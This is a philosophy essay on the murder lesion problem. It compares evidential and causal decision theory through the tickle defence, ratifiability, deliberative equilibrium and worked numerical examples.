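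With Joyce's numbers, everyone shoots under CDT, and the average payoff is 2. Under personal decision theory, only the 80% without the lesion shoot, and the average is 8. But the estimates can be correct in Sjölander's sense only if each person in effect knows whether she has the lesion, and Mary doesn't know this. Many causal decision theorists would also object that CDT already uses the agent's own credences rather than a population average. Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT that way.

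Mary is somewhere in between. She can't see the lesion, but she can notice some of its effects on her. How much she can learn from them depends on how the lesion leads people to shoot.

### How a lesion can cause an act

Egan says only that the lesion makes people more likely to attempt murder. It could do so in at least four ways:

- **Through desires.** People with the lesion want the tyrant dead more than other people do, or feel an urge to pull the trigger.
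- **Through beliefs.** People with the lesion overestimate their aim, so shooting looks like a better bet to them.
- **Through the decision rule.** People with the lesion want and believe the same things as everyone else but reason differently about what to do, perhaps by following CDT when others follow EDT.
- **Past deliberation.** The lesion makes a person's finger tighten on the trigger whatever she has decided.

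Sjölander's causal graph for the smoking lesion problem helps distinguish these. It has one variable for the agent's decision theory and another for her picture of the world, including the utility she expects from each act. These two variables completely determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT. So if an arrow runs directly from the lesion to smoking, some people in the population must follow neither theory. Arrows from the lesion to the agent's theory or picture of the world are optional, and Sjölander leaves them out of his main example.

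Without those arrows, the correlation between the lesion and smoking comes entirely from people who follow neither theory. If Susan knows she follows EDT, she knows she is not one of them, so her smoking would give her no evidence about the lesion. Under EDT, she should then smoke, assuming, as usual, that smoking is harmless. Sjölander's followers of EDT can still refrain only because he defines them as using the population's averages.

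### The tickle defence

A known fact *screens off* the act from the lesion when, given that fact, the act carries no further evidence about the lesion. In symbols,

P(lesion | act and fact) = P(lesion | fact)

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a literal tickle. Suppose a person facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

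According to the tickle defence, a person's own desires in the smoking lesion problem also give her the evidence about the lesion that her choice would otherwise provide. Suppose that 30% of the people who would enjoy smoking have the lesion, and that the rate is the same among those who smoke and those who don't. Susan knows that she would enjoy smoking, so she should think she has a 30% chance of having the lesion whether she smokes or refrains. EDT then values smoking at 697,000 and refraining at 696,000, so she should smoke.

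Mary's case needs a little more arithmetic. Joyce's version says that 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the rest shoot, but not why. Suppose that the lesion works through an urge. Of the people with the lesion, 90% feel the urge, and so do 10% of the people without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 88.75% of the people who feel the urge shoot, and 1.25% of the people who don't feel it shoot. These rates reproduce Joyce's frequencies:

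Shooting, given the lesion: 0.9 × 0.8875 + 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.8

Shooting, given no lesion: 0.1 × 0.8875 + 0.9 × 0.0125 = 0.1

In a population of 4,000, the numbers come out whole:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, shoot | 639 | 284 | 69% |
| Urge, refrain | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| No urge, shoot | 1 | 36 | 3% |
| No urge, refrain | 79 | 2,844 | 3% |

Of the 960 people who shoot, 640, or two-thirds, have the lesion. But shooting is evidence of the lesion only because it is evidence of the urge. Among people who feel the urge, the lesion is equally common in those who shoot and those who refrain, and the same is true among people who don't feel it.

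If Mary notices that she feels the urge, she should put the lesion at 9/13, or about 69%, before she supposes either act. Supposing that she shoots doesn't change this. EDT and CDT therefore put the same probability into the same formula:

Value of shooting, with the urge = 10 − 40 × 9/13 ≈ −17.7

If she notices that she doesn't feel it, the probability is 1/37, or about 3%, for both theories:

Value of shooting, without the urge = 10 − 40 × 1/37 ≈ 8.9

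CDT no longer recommends shooting to a woman with murderous urges, and EDT no longer recommends that everyone refrain. Both theories do better when people know about their urges. If all 4,000 people checked for the urge and then followed either theory, the 2,960 without it would shoot, and the population would average 6.6. That is much closer to the 8 they would average if they could see the lesion itself than to the 2 if everyone shot.

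The people in the table act on their urges rather than on expected value. Nearly nine in ten of those who feel the urge take a shot worth −17.7, while almost everyone without it passes up a shot worth 8.9. If Mary follows a decision theory, her act will come about differently from theirs. She can still use the table to infer the lesion from the urge, because the urge comes before any reasoning about what to do.

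Writers disagree about how much the defence achieves. Neal wonders whether it is too clever. He suspects that people use causal reasoning to conclude that Susan should smoke, and that the defence is an afterthought that removes causation from their reasoning. He may be right about how people reason, but that doesn't show that EDT gives the wrong advice to a woman who knows what she wants. Ahmed objects that a person who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, so her case can't help decide between the theories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence yields a version of EDT that recommends smoking, but think EDT fails for similar reasons in other problems where the defence doesn't help.

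### When the agent misreads herself

The urge example assumes that Mary can tell whether she feels the urge. Suppose instead that one person in ten gets this wrong, whether or not she has the lesion. If Mary looks inward and finds no urge, she should think the probability that she has the lesion is about 5%, so shooting has a value of 7.9 under CDT. But hardly anyone without the urge shoots, so if Mary shoots, there is a good chance that she had an urge and missed it. The probability that she has the lesion, given that she finds no urge *and* shoots, is about 52%, so shooting has a value of −10.6 under EDT.

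So the original disagreement returns even though Mary is right about her urges nine times out of ten. With these frequencies, a 2% error rate would be enough to cause it. A person who finds an urge is less affected, since she should still refrain under both theories.

Mistakes this large don't seem far-fetched. Lewis thought that people who dither or deceive themselves learn more about themselves by making a decision than by any amount of imagining one. *Egan and Agents* cites this to support the view that a person could get no evidence about her condition until she acts. If such cases are possible, the tickle defence can show that EDT gives sensible advice to people who know themselves well, but not that the problem never arises.

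A lesion that acts after deliberation is an even harder case for the defence. Suppose Mary knows all her desires and beliefs and has decided to lower the gun, but the lesion then tightens her finger and fires the gun. The shot is strong evidence that she has the lesion, and she could not have got that evidence earlier from anything she knew about her own mind.

### Metatickles

Eells thought the defence didn't need a felt urge. In his version, the act is screened off by a *metatickle*, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option, and that the agent believes this about herself. If she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, she already knows everything she could learn about the common cause from her act.

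Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, reached a similar conclusion without relying on a common cause. He held that a person acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she started with. Her act may be informative while she is still making up her mind, but by the end she has learned nearly all she could from it.

As Huttegger points out, neither of them said enough about how deliberation gets the agent to this point. Skyrms tried to model the deliberation and found that the agent might not reach that point. Huttegger presents the argument for Newcomb's problem, but it works the same way for Susan. Skyrms assumed that an agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better. He also assumed that the gap between P(lesion | smoke) and P(lesion | refrain) shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of either act.

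Suppose Susan starts out undecided, with a large gap. EDT then favours refraining, so she becomes more confident that she will refrain, and the gap shrinks. But refraining looks better only while the gap is larger than about 0.00102, the threshold from the original smoking lesion problem. Below that, smoking looks better, and she becomes less confident that she will refrain. She ends up nearly sure that she will refrain but can't become completely sure. Her deliberation would end in smoking only if she had been almost certain from the start that she would smoke.

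Huttegger thinks the gap should instead shrink, because the agent is learning about her own inclinations, which can happen while she is still undecided. Once the gap has closed, it doesn't reopen. On this model, Susan may lean towards refraining for a while, but the gap eventually becomes too small to outweigh the 1,000 that smoking is worth, and she ends up certain that she will smoke, wherever she started. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

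The model shows that Eells's idea is compatible with a reasonable account of deliberation. Huttegger assumes that the gap closes, so the model doesn't show that it will close for any particular person. Closing the gap makes EDT and CDT use the same probability of the lesion, but it doesn't determine that probability. This doesn't matter for Susan, who gains 1,000 from smoking at any probability, but Mary should shoot if the probability is 0.2 and refrain if it is 0.3, so the agreement between the theories doesn't yet settle what she should do.

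### A lesion that changes how people decide

Eells's argument covers lesions that work through beliefs and desires. A lesion could instead affect which decision theory people follow. Robert Nozick discussed a case like this in 1969, but Eells and Ahmed both dismissed the possibility.

Ahmed argues that if the lesion causes smoking in any realistic way, it should also do so in people who have never heard of it. These people don't know that smoking is evidence of anything, so EDT and CDT give them the same advice, and switching them from one theory to the other wouldn't change whether they smoke. The lesion must therefore cause smoking in some way other than by changing which theory people follow, and it presumably works the same way on people who know about it.

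Neal accepts this argument for a population that includes such people, but he describes a population without them. In his story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Everyone also wanted to smoke, but wanted to avoid cancer much more. Some smoked and others didn't. Researchers later discovered that there really was a correlation. A randomized trial of smoking found no difference in cancer rates, and interviews found no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The only explanation left seems to be a common cause that affects both cancer and the way people decide.

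Eells raised a different objection, that a rational person's decision rule doesn't depend on whether she has a lesion. Neal replies that this would require everyone in the population to have settled the dispute between EDT and CDT correctly. People who are merely *trying* to be rational can get it wrong, and decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show that many do, whichever side is right. This reply seems convincing. Eells's assumption may suit ideally rational agents, but the frequencies in these problems come from ordinary people.

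Neal thinks Susan should smoke in his version too, but that EDT seems to recommend refraining, because no tickle comes before her decision. He compares her to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. It would be odd for her to try to avoid cancer by doing something she considers irrational. He allows that there might be an argument that EDT doesn't recommend refraining, but he doesn't look for one.

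If the lesion affects smoking only through the choice of decision theory, then once Susan knows which theory she follows, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. So if she knows that she follows EDT, EDT recommends smoking. But then people who know that they follow EDT smoke, so they can't be the non-smokers in the story.

The same applies to Mary. Suppose that 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the rest follow CDT, that the others follow EDT, and that only the followers of CDT shoot. If Mary knows that she follows CDT, she should assign a probability of 2/3 to having the lesion, and CDT implies that she should not shoot. If she knows that she follows EDT, she should assign it 1/19, and EDT implies that she should shoot. So each theory recommends the opposite of what its followers supposedly do. The story is consistent only if people don't know which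 theory they follow or don't take it into account. Neal allows for this, since he says that people may use a decision rule unconsciously. His case is therefore possible, but like the case of the missed urge, it depends on limited self-knowledge.

### Refraining to avoid bad news

The philosopher Huw Price defends EDT by examining the agent's reason for refraining. *Egan and Agents* discusses his example of Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A pre-migraine state causes people to eat chocolate and later causes a migraine, but the chocolate itself does no harm. EDT appears to imply that Coco should give up chocolate.

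Price replies that most people who don't eat chocolate aren't tempted by it. If Coco refrained, it would be to avoid evidence that he was in the pre-migraine state. Few people refrain for this reason, and Coco has no idea how common the state is among them. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and enjoy the chocolate.

*Egan and Agents* objects that, by the same reasoning, Paul should press the button that kills all psychopaths, since he doesn't know what proportion of the people who refrain for his reasons are psychopaths. The paper then suggests how Price could reply. Paul doesn't need to know this proportion, because he is certain to survive if he doesn't press the button, whether or not he is a psychopath. He only needs the probability that he is a psychopath if he does press it, which is high.

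This applies to Mary. Refraining is worth 0 to her with or without the lesion, so it doesn't matter how common the lesion is among people who refrain for her reasons. EDT can recommend that Coco eat the chocolate and that Mary not shoot, the combination Egan wanted.

But people's reasons for shooting should matter too. Most people who shoot presumably act on an urge. If Mary shot because she calculated that shooting was worth 2, she too would belong to a small and unusual group, and we can't infer from Joyce's frequencies that two-thirds of *that* group have the lesion. Price's argument saves EDT's verdict on Mary only if people who shoot after a calculation have the lesion about as often as those who shoot on an urge.

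### Giving every option the same probability

*Egan and Agents* modifies EDT for agents who have no evidence about their condition until they act. The modification starts from the fact that an agent who compares two options has to imagine the evidence from an act she won't perform. Suppose Coco thinks he has a 90% chance of being in the pre-migraine state if he eats chocolate and a 20% chance if he refrains. The 20% is misleading if he is in that state, and the 90% is misleading if he isn't. Either way, EDT treats the options as if they differed in his chance of a migraine, even though Coco knows they don't.

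The diagnosis applies whenever three conditions hold:

1. The agent's credence in some hidden feature differs between her options.
2. Her choice has no effect on the feature.
3. The feature makes a difference to how much she values what will happen.

When all three hold, she uses one fictional credence for every option. It applies only to this decision, and she goes on believing what her evidence supports. The default is the simple average of the original credences. For Coco this is (0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.55. If a migraine is worth −100 and chocolate is worth 1, the effect is as follows:

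| | Eat chocolate | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EDT | −89 | −20 |
| Modified EDT | −54 | −55 |

Eating the chocolate is better than not eating it by exactly the value of the chocolate, whatever the shared credence is. By the same reasoning, an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes.

Egan's cases also meet the three conditions, but the shared credence affects the verdict in them because the hidden feature changes the act's effects. In the paper's example, Paul is also 90% confident that he is a psychopath if he presses the button and 20% confident if he doesn't. With the average of 55%, pressing is worth −51.5 and not pressing is worth −5.5, so he should not press it. The modified theory also gives Egan's verdict on Joyce's version of the murder lesion problem, where the average of 2/3 and 1/19 is about 0.36, which makes shooting worth −4.4.

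The modified theory does less well with Egan's own version, where a hit is worth 10 and a miss −10. Suppose, as before, that Mary's credence that she would hit is 0.7 overall and 0.3 given that she shoots, and that she would miss only if she had the lesion. If she is one-third confident that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion must be 0.7 given that she shoots and 0.1 given that she refrains. The average of the two is 0.4, so shooting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. On this theory she should shoot, although she would probably miss if she did.

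A different level of confidence wouldn't help. Mary's overall credence in the lesion is 0.3, so her credence given that she refrains must be lower. The average is therefore always below 0.5, so shooting always ranks above refraining.

*Egan and Agents* allows an agent to depart from the simple average when a mistake would be disastrous. Paul may use 90% for both options because the mistake could kill him. Mary could likewise use her credence conditional on shooting, which would restore the verdict that she should refrain. But in Egan's version she would lose no more from a miss than she would gain from a hit, so it is hard to see why caution should require this. The paper leaves open whether rationality determines how much weight to give such risks, so the theory may not determine what Mary should do.

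The average also depends on how finely Mary describes her options. Suppose that in Joyce's version she can refrain by lowering the gun, handing it to a friend or walking away, and that each would leave her credence in the lesion at 1/19. With these four options, the average falls to about 0.21 and shooting becomes worth 1.8. Mary should then shoot, only because refraining has been counted as three options instead of one.

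She could avoid this by weighting each conditional credence by how likely she thinks she is to take that option, since splitting an option would then split its weight. *Egan and Agents* rightly rules out such weights. In Joyce's version they give 0.24 × 2/3 + 0.76 × 1/19 = 0.2, the probability that CDT used at the start, so the modified EDT would again recommend that Mary shoot.

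## Let the agent update on her own deliberation

In Joyce's version of the case, CDT favours shooting because Mary puts the probability of the lesion at 0.2. That figure assumes that her chance of shooting is 24%, the same as anyone else's in the population. But once she works out that shooting is worth 2 and refraining 0, she has reason to think she will shoot, since she means to do whatever she thinks best. Shooting is evidence of the lesion, so she should now find the lesion more likely and shooting less attractive.

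### The first answer undermines itself

Suppose that P(lesion | shoot) stays at 2/3 and P(lesion | refrain) stays at 1/19 while Mary deliberates. If *s* is her credence that she will shoot, her credence that she has the lesion is

P(lesion) = s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/19

The CDT value of shooting is still 10 − 40 × P(lesion), so it now depends on *s*:

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | CDT value of shooting |
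|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 7.9 |
| 24% | 20% | 2 |
| 32% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 36% | −4.4 |
| 100% | 67% | −16.7 |

Each extra percentage point of confidence that she will shoot lowers the value of shooting by about a quarter of a unit. If she becomes convinced that she will shoot, CDT favours refraining. If that convinces her that she will refrain, CDT again favours shooting.

### Death in Damascus

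The standard example of an unstable decision is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced along with their version of CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that names a city for each day, based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. The man will die only if the book names the city he is in. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo.

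*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives a version in which the man values his life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death predicts perfectly. If the man is 90% confident that he will stay, he is also 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 100 under CDT and fleeing is worth 899. But if he becomes confident that he will flee, he should expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. EDT avoids this instability and recommends staying, because the man will die wherever he goes and staying saves the dollar.

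Mary's problem is unstable in the same way, but she has a safe option, while the man risks his life in either city. This may be why many people have a firm view about what Mary should do but not about where the man should go.

### Neither option is ratifiable

An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best when the agent supposes she has decided on it. To test an option under CDT, Mary supposes that she has irrevocably decided on it, adjusts her credence in the lesion, and compares the options again.

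- **Shooting.** If she has decided to shoot, her credence in the lesion is 2/3. Shooting is worth −16.7 and refraining is worth 0, so she would rather refrain.
- **Refraining.** If she has decided to refrain, her credence in the lesion is 1/19. Shooting is worth 7.9, so she would rather shoot.

Neither option passes. Smoking passes in Susan's case, and taking both boxes passes in Newcomb's problem, because each is the better option whatever the agent believes about the hidden facts.

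An agent who chooses an option that fails the test can foresee wishing that she had chosen differently. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends a maxim, named after Edith Piaf, on which nobody who is fully rational can predict that she will come to regret what she decides. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes a strong version, which forbids any choice that the agent knows she will regret, from a weak version, which forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative that she would not regret. If shooting and refraining are Mary's only options, the weak version forbids neither. The strong version forbids both, so Egan can't use it against shooting without also ruling out the refraining that he recommends.

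Perhaps Mary could decide by tossing a coin. This works in a symmetric Death in Damascus, where the man doesn't mind the journey, as long as Death can't predict the toss. Once the man has decided to leave it to a fair coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he has no reason to wish he had chosen a city outright.

Joyce points out that deciding by coin toss doesn't work for Mary. If people with the lesion are no more likely than others to use a coin, her decision to use one leaves her credence that she has the lesion at 0.2. Shooting outright is then worth 2, while shooting only if the coin lands heads is worth 1, so she would prefer to skip the toss and shoot. Changing the coin's bias doesn't help, since any chance of refraining brings the value below 2.

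### Deliberation step by step

Skyrms's model of deliberation, which gave the surprising result about Susan, lets Mary take account of her own evaluations gradually. It has her repeat four steps:

1. She works out how likely the lesion is, given how likely she now thinks she is to shoot.
2. She uses that probability to calculate the CDT value of shooting.
3. If shooting is worth more than refraining, she becomes somewhat more confident that she will shoot. If it is worth less, she becomes somewhat less confident.
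4. She returns to the first step with her new credence.

Skyrms says that a rule of this kind "seeks the good". It doesn't fix how far Mary's credence should move each time. To see the model at work, suppose that it moves by two percentage points for each unit of difference between the values of the options:

| Round | Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
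| Start | 24.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 28.0% | 22.5% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 30.0% | 23.7% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 31.1% | 24.3% | 0.26 |
| Limit | 32.1% | 25.0% | 0 |

The changes get smaller because shooting becomes less attractive as Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot. If she starts out 90% confident instead, her credence falls to 62%, then 47%, 40% and 36%, approaching the same limit from above.

The limit is a *deliberative equilibrium*, a state of belief that no longer changes when the agent takes account of her own evaluation of the options. It can be found without going through the rounds. Mary's credences stop moving when shooting and refraining are worth the same, which happens when her credence in the lesion is 1/4. So

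s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/19 = 1/4

s = (1/4 − 1/19) ÷ (2/3 − 1/19) = 9/28 ≈ 0.32

If a rule moves her too far at once, she may not reach the equilibrium. With ten percentage points per unit instead of two, she would go from 24% to 44%, down to 15% and then up to 57%, in ever wider swings. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that such swings don't occur in Death in Damascus if the agent's credences change continuously, and that even an agent who moves in jumps will settle down if the jumps shrink over time.

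### Which probabilities should stay fixed?

The figure of 9/28 depends on an assumption that Joyce calls free updating. Mary treats her growing inclination to shoot as a new fact about herself and keeps P(lesion | shoot) and P(lesion | refrain) fixed. Her views about what the lesion does to people like her then have to change. At equilibrium, she must think that she would have an 86% chance of shooting with the lesion and a 14% chance without it, compared with 80% and 10% in the population.

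Under constrained updating, she keeps those two rates fixed and lets the other probabilities move. The equilibrium still comes at a credence of 1/4 in the lesion, because that is where the options are worth the same, but her credence that she will shoot is lower:

P(shoot) = 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.275

Joyce connects the two methods with views about free will. A free updater thinks she is more likely to shoot than most people, whether or not she has the lesion. A constrained updater thinks she is no different from other people, so if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is 10% however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce leans towards constrained updating for this case but admits that he has no principled argument against the alternative.

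The choice between free and constrained updating makes only a small difference here, but it matters more with the numbers in Joyce's 2009 talk. In that version, 30% of people have the lesion, 70% of those who have it shoot, 10% of the rest shoot, and a miss is only as bad as a hit is good. Mary ends up 60% confident that she will shoot if she updates freely, but 40% confident if her updating is constrained. Joyce's conclusion in the talk that a rational Mary will lean towards refraining therefore depends on constrained updating, the method he is unsure about.

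### What Mary may do at equilibrium

Joyce defends CDT by distinguishing between evaluating options and acting on the evaluation. At every moment, Mary should evaluate shooting by her current credences, so she is right to value it at 2 when she starts. But she shouldn't act on that value unless her credences reflect all the available evidence about what her acts would cause and allow her to be confident that she will do what she evaluates as best.

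Her initial credences fail both conditions. They leave out the evidence that she prefers shooting, and the value of 2 depends on her being unlikely to shoot. At equilibrium, learning that the options are worth the same gives her no reason to change her credence in the lesion. She can also be sure that she will choose an option with the highest value, because both have it. Joyce therefore rejects Egan's claim that CDT requires Mary to shoot. In his view she may rationally shoot or refrain, and either way she is picking between options she values equally.

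Joyce explains the credence of 32% by comparing it with an interpretation of game theory that he takes from Robert Aumann. When game theorists say that a player chooses "up" with probability 1/2, they can mean that her opponent is 50% confident that she will choose it, rather than that she tosses a coin. Mary has no opponent, so Joyce takes the equilibrium probabilities to measure how strongly her motives incline her to each act. She may believe that people with her motives shoot 32% of the time without believing that *she* has a 32% chance of shooting.

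Arntzenius has a stricter view of Mary's beliefs. Armendt explains that Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational person is never out of equilibrium, because otherwise she would at some stage have the wrong credences. For him, the rounds of deliberation only help to show that an equilibrium exists. He also identifies a mixed act with a state of belief, so if Mary acts while 32% confident that she will shoot, she thereby performs the mixed act of shooting with probability 32%. Armendt takes him to recommend this mixed act. Levinstein and Soares instead read him as holding that CDT settles only what the agent should believe, not which acts are rational.

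Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, asks whether indecision is anything more than uncertainty about what one will do, and suggests that Arntzenius thinks it isn't. That view seems incomplete, because a woman who has firmly decided to refrain but knows that her finger may slip could also be 32% confident that she will shoot, without being undecided. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, makes the more technical objection that in many of Egan's cases the proposal to end deliberation in a mixed decision depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

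### Acting before the equilibrium

Armendt thinks CDT needs none of these additions. At each moment it endorses whichever act has the highest value given the agent's current credences, so its endorsement can change as Mary deliberates. She should shoot if she acts on her initial credences, and refrain if she has come to think she probably has the lesion. If she has reached the equilibrium, she can do either.

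On this account, Egan's mistake is to judge CDT by its initial recommendation. According to Armendt, shooting seems irrational because readers notice that Mary's preference for shooting suggests that she has the lesion, conclude that she should refrain, and stop there. If they continued, they would notice that her new preference for refraining suggests that she *lacks* the lesion, which is a reason to shoot.

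This explanation seems incomplete because it doesn't account for why nearly everyone who stops early stops at the same point, with Mary refraining. Joyce suspects that framing and loss aversion play a part. In his version of the case, Mary has more to regret if she shoots, since shooting is worth −16.7 once she has decided on it, while she gives up only 7.9 by refraining. But Egan's verdict doesn't seem to depend on this difference. In Egan's version, with the credences used earlier for an agent who is one-third confident that she will shoot, Mary expects to lose 4 if she decides to shoot and to miss out on 8 if she decides to refrain, yet Egan still thinks she should refrain. A simpler explanation is that people judge an act by how things will probably go for someone who does it, which is close to what EDT recommends.

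Armendt's account has an advantage when time is short. Joyce requires Mary to use all the free evidence, but deliberation takes time, and an agent deciding whether to shoot a tyrant may not have much. Armendt thinks it can be rational for her to act on the credences she has when her time runs out.

The drawback, as the example above shows, is that CDT's verdict depends on where deliberation stops. Starting from 24%, Mary values shooting above refraining in every round before the limit, so if she has to stop in any of those rounds, CDT's verdict is that she should shoot. If she had started at 90% and had to stop early, the verdict would have been that she should refrain. Armendt accepts this dependence and finds neither verdict counterintuitive given what Mary believes at the time. Egan's supporters will find the verdict that she should shoot just as objectionable as when CDT gave it without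 any deliberation.

Armendt recommends that agents who see where their deliberation is heading just pick an option. They don't need to work out that the equilibrium is at 9/28, because they know that the options will be tied when they get there. He thinks that Joyce and Arntzenius can accept the same advice. This shortcut is useful in complicated problems, where few people could calculate the equilibrium.

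### Does deliberation bring EDT to the same place?

A follower of EDT can deliberate in a similar way. In Huttegger's model, deliberation gradually closes the gap between the probabilities of the hidden state given each act, and EDT comes to agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applies the model to unstable problems and finds that the two theories don't generally come to agree there.

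Khan's example is a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Let *x* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the traveller stays, and *y* the probability that he is in Aleppo given that she flees. Under EDT,

Value of staying = 10x

Value of fleeing = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

The two are equal when x + y = 0.9. She becomes more inclined to stay if the sum is higher and more inclined to flee if it is lower.

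Khan then supposes that the two probabilities approach each other at the same rate and meet at their average, since neither seems a better guide than the other. Their sum therefore stays constant. If it is above 0.9, the traveller ends up certain that she will stay, and if it is below 0.9, she ends up certain that she will flee. If Death is 99% reliable, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.99, so their sum is 1 and she stays.

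Joyce's kind of deliberation instead leads a follower of CDT to an equilibrium in which she is unsure whether she will flee. Khan puts the probability of fleeing at 0.474, though the payoffs and the 99% reliability seem to give about 0.449. The difference doesn't affect the argument. A follower of EDT could reach either figure only if she started there, or if the two processes in the model, her changing inclination and the closing gap, happened to run at exactly the right speeds. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced.

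Newcomb's problem is easier because what matters there is the *difference* between the two conditional probabilities, which closing the gap always brings to zero.

Khan mentions the murder lesion as similar in structure to Death in Damascus. Its payoffs differ slightly in form, because refraining is worth 0 in both states, so only P(lesion | shoot) matters under EDT. Suppose Mary starts with P(lesion | shoot) = 2/3 and P(lesion | refrain) = 1/19. If the two probabilities meet at their average of 0.36, she ends up certain that she will refrain. If they meet below 1/4, she ends up certain that she will shoot. A follower of CDT who updates freely instead reaches a 32% probability of shooting.

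### Do deliberating agents lose on average?

Levinstein and Soares object that followers of CDT do badly even after this deliberation. In their version of Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is a 50.05% credence in staying. They assume that the agent can toss a mental coin of any bias, that she will want one that matches her equilibrium credences, and that Death can predict how it lands. So nearly half the time, the agent pays a dollar to flee to the city where she dies.

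They reinforce the point with a case from Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. Without it, she is certain to die. But wherever she thinks Death is, the CDT value of buying the coin is 499, and at least one of staying and fleeing is worth 500 or more, so under CDT she should turn down the coin. More deliberation doesn't help her, because no credence about where Death is would make buying the coin the best option.

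In the murder lesion problem, they assume an almost perfect correlation, so that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and misses, and nearly everyone who refrains lacks it. They calculate that followers of CDT shoot 25% of the time and lose 30 when they do, for an average of 0.25 × (−30) = −7.5. Someone who never shoots gets 0.

Levinstein and Soares also say that the probability of shooting is 25% however strong the correlation is. This is a mistake. The equilibrium credence *in the lesion* is always 25% with these payoffs. The credence in shooting depends on the two conditional probabilities:

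P(shoot) = (1/4 − P(lesion | refrain)) ÷ (P(lesion | shoot) − P(lesion | refrain))

| P(lesion given shooting) | P(lesion given refraining) | Equilibrium P(shoot) | Average payoff if she shoots that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | −7.5 |
| 2/3 | 1/19 | 32% | −5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 37.5% | −3.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% | −1 |

A perfect correlation guarantees that the two credences are equal. With an imperfect correlation, they can be equal only by coincidence, as when the conditional probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. If both conditional probabilities are below 1/4, or both are above it, the problem isn't unstable. The mistake doesn't rescue CDT, though, since the average is negative in every row.

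The figure of −7.5 also requires a quarter of the agents to have the lesion and shoot, but in the story only a fifth of people have the lesion. If everyone with the lesion shoots and nobody else does, the average is 0.2 × (−30) = −6. Mary's equilibrium credence that she has the lesion is 25% because she has taken her own inclinations into account, but her credence doesn't change how many people have it.

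A defender of CDT can also deny that the equilibrium credences match how often anyone shoots. On Joyce's view, Mary may pick either option and doesn't have to toss a coin weighted by those credences, so she may refrain every time and lose nothing. Whether agents who do shoot lose on average also depends on how they pick. If the lesion has no influence on how people break the tie, only a fifth of those who pick shooting have it, and shooting is worth 2 on average. The losses in the table occur only if people with the lesion are still more likely to shoot after deliberating. Joyce accepts that if the lesion does affect how people pick, Mary would regret whatever she did, but he sees nothing irrational in this if she has no ratifiable option.

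This reply shows that CDT doesn't commit Mary to losing 7.5, or any other amount. But it leaves her free to shoot even if she knows that people who deliberate as she does and then shoot usually miss. She also can't make a habit of refraining without breaking the tie that makes refraining permissible. If she knows that she always refrains in such cases, her credence that she will shoot should be close to zero, so her credence in the lesion should be about 5%. Shooting is then worth 7.9, and CDT favours it again.

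## Decide whether the agent chooses an act, a decision or a policy

The calculations so far have treated Mary's choice as one between shooting and refraining, which assumes that she will shoot if she decides to. This assumption is harmless in most puzzles, where the agent only has to open a box or light a cigarette. It is riskier here because Joyce describes the people who don't fire as unable to bring themselves to shoot, and in his 2009 talk he explains that "one needs nerve to kill". So the 760 people in the bottom row of his table may have decided to shoot and then frozen, rather than chosen to refrain.

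### What a decision to shoot is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people in Mary's position all decide to shoot. The lesion has no influence on what they decide, but it steadies their nerve (while still ruining their aim), so 80% of the people with the lesion pull the trigger and only 10% of the others do:

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 160 (all miss) | 80 (all hit) | 240 |
| Freeze | 40 | 720 | 760 |

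These are Joyce's frequencies with a different story behind them. A decision to shoot now leads to a shot 24% of the time. The shot is still strong evidence of the lesion, but the decision is no evidence at all, since 200 of the 1,000 people who made it have the lesion, the same proportion as in the whole population. EDT and CDT therefore agree about what the decision is worth:

Value of deciding to shoot = 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

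Deciding to refrain is worth 0, so it is the right decision for Mary under both theories. The advice is also stable, because neither decision would change her credence in the lesion.

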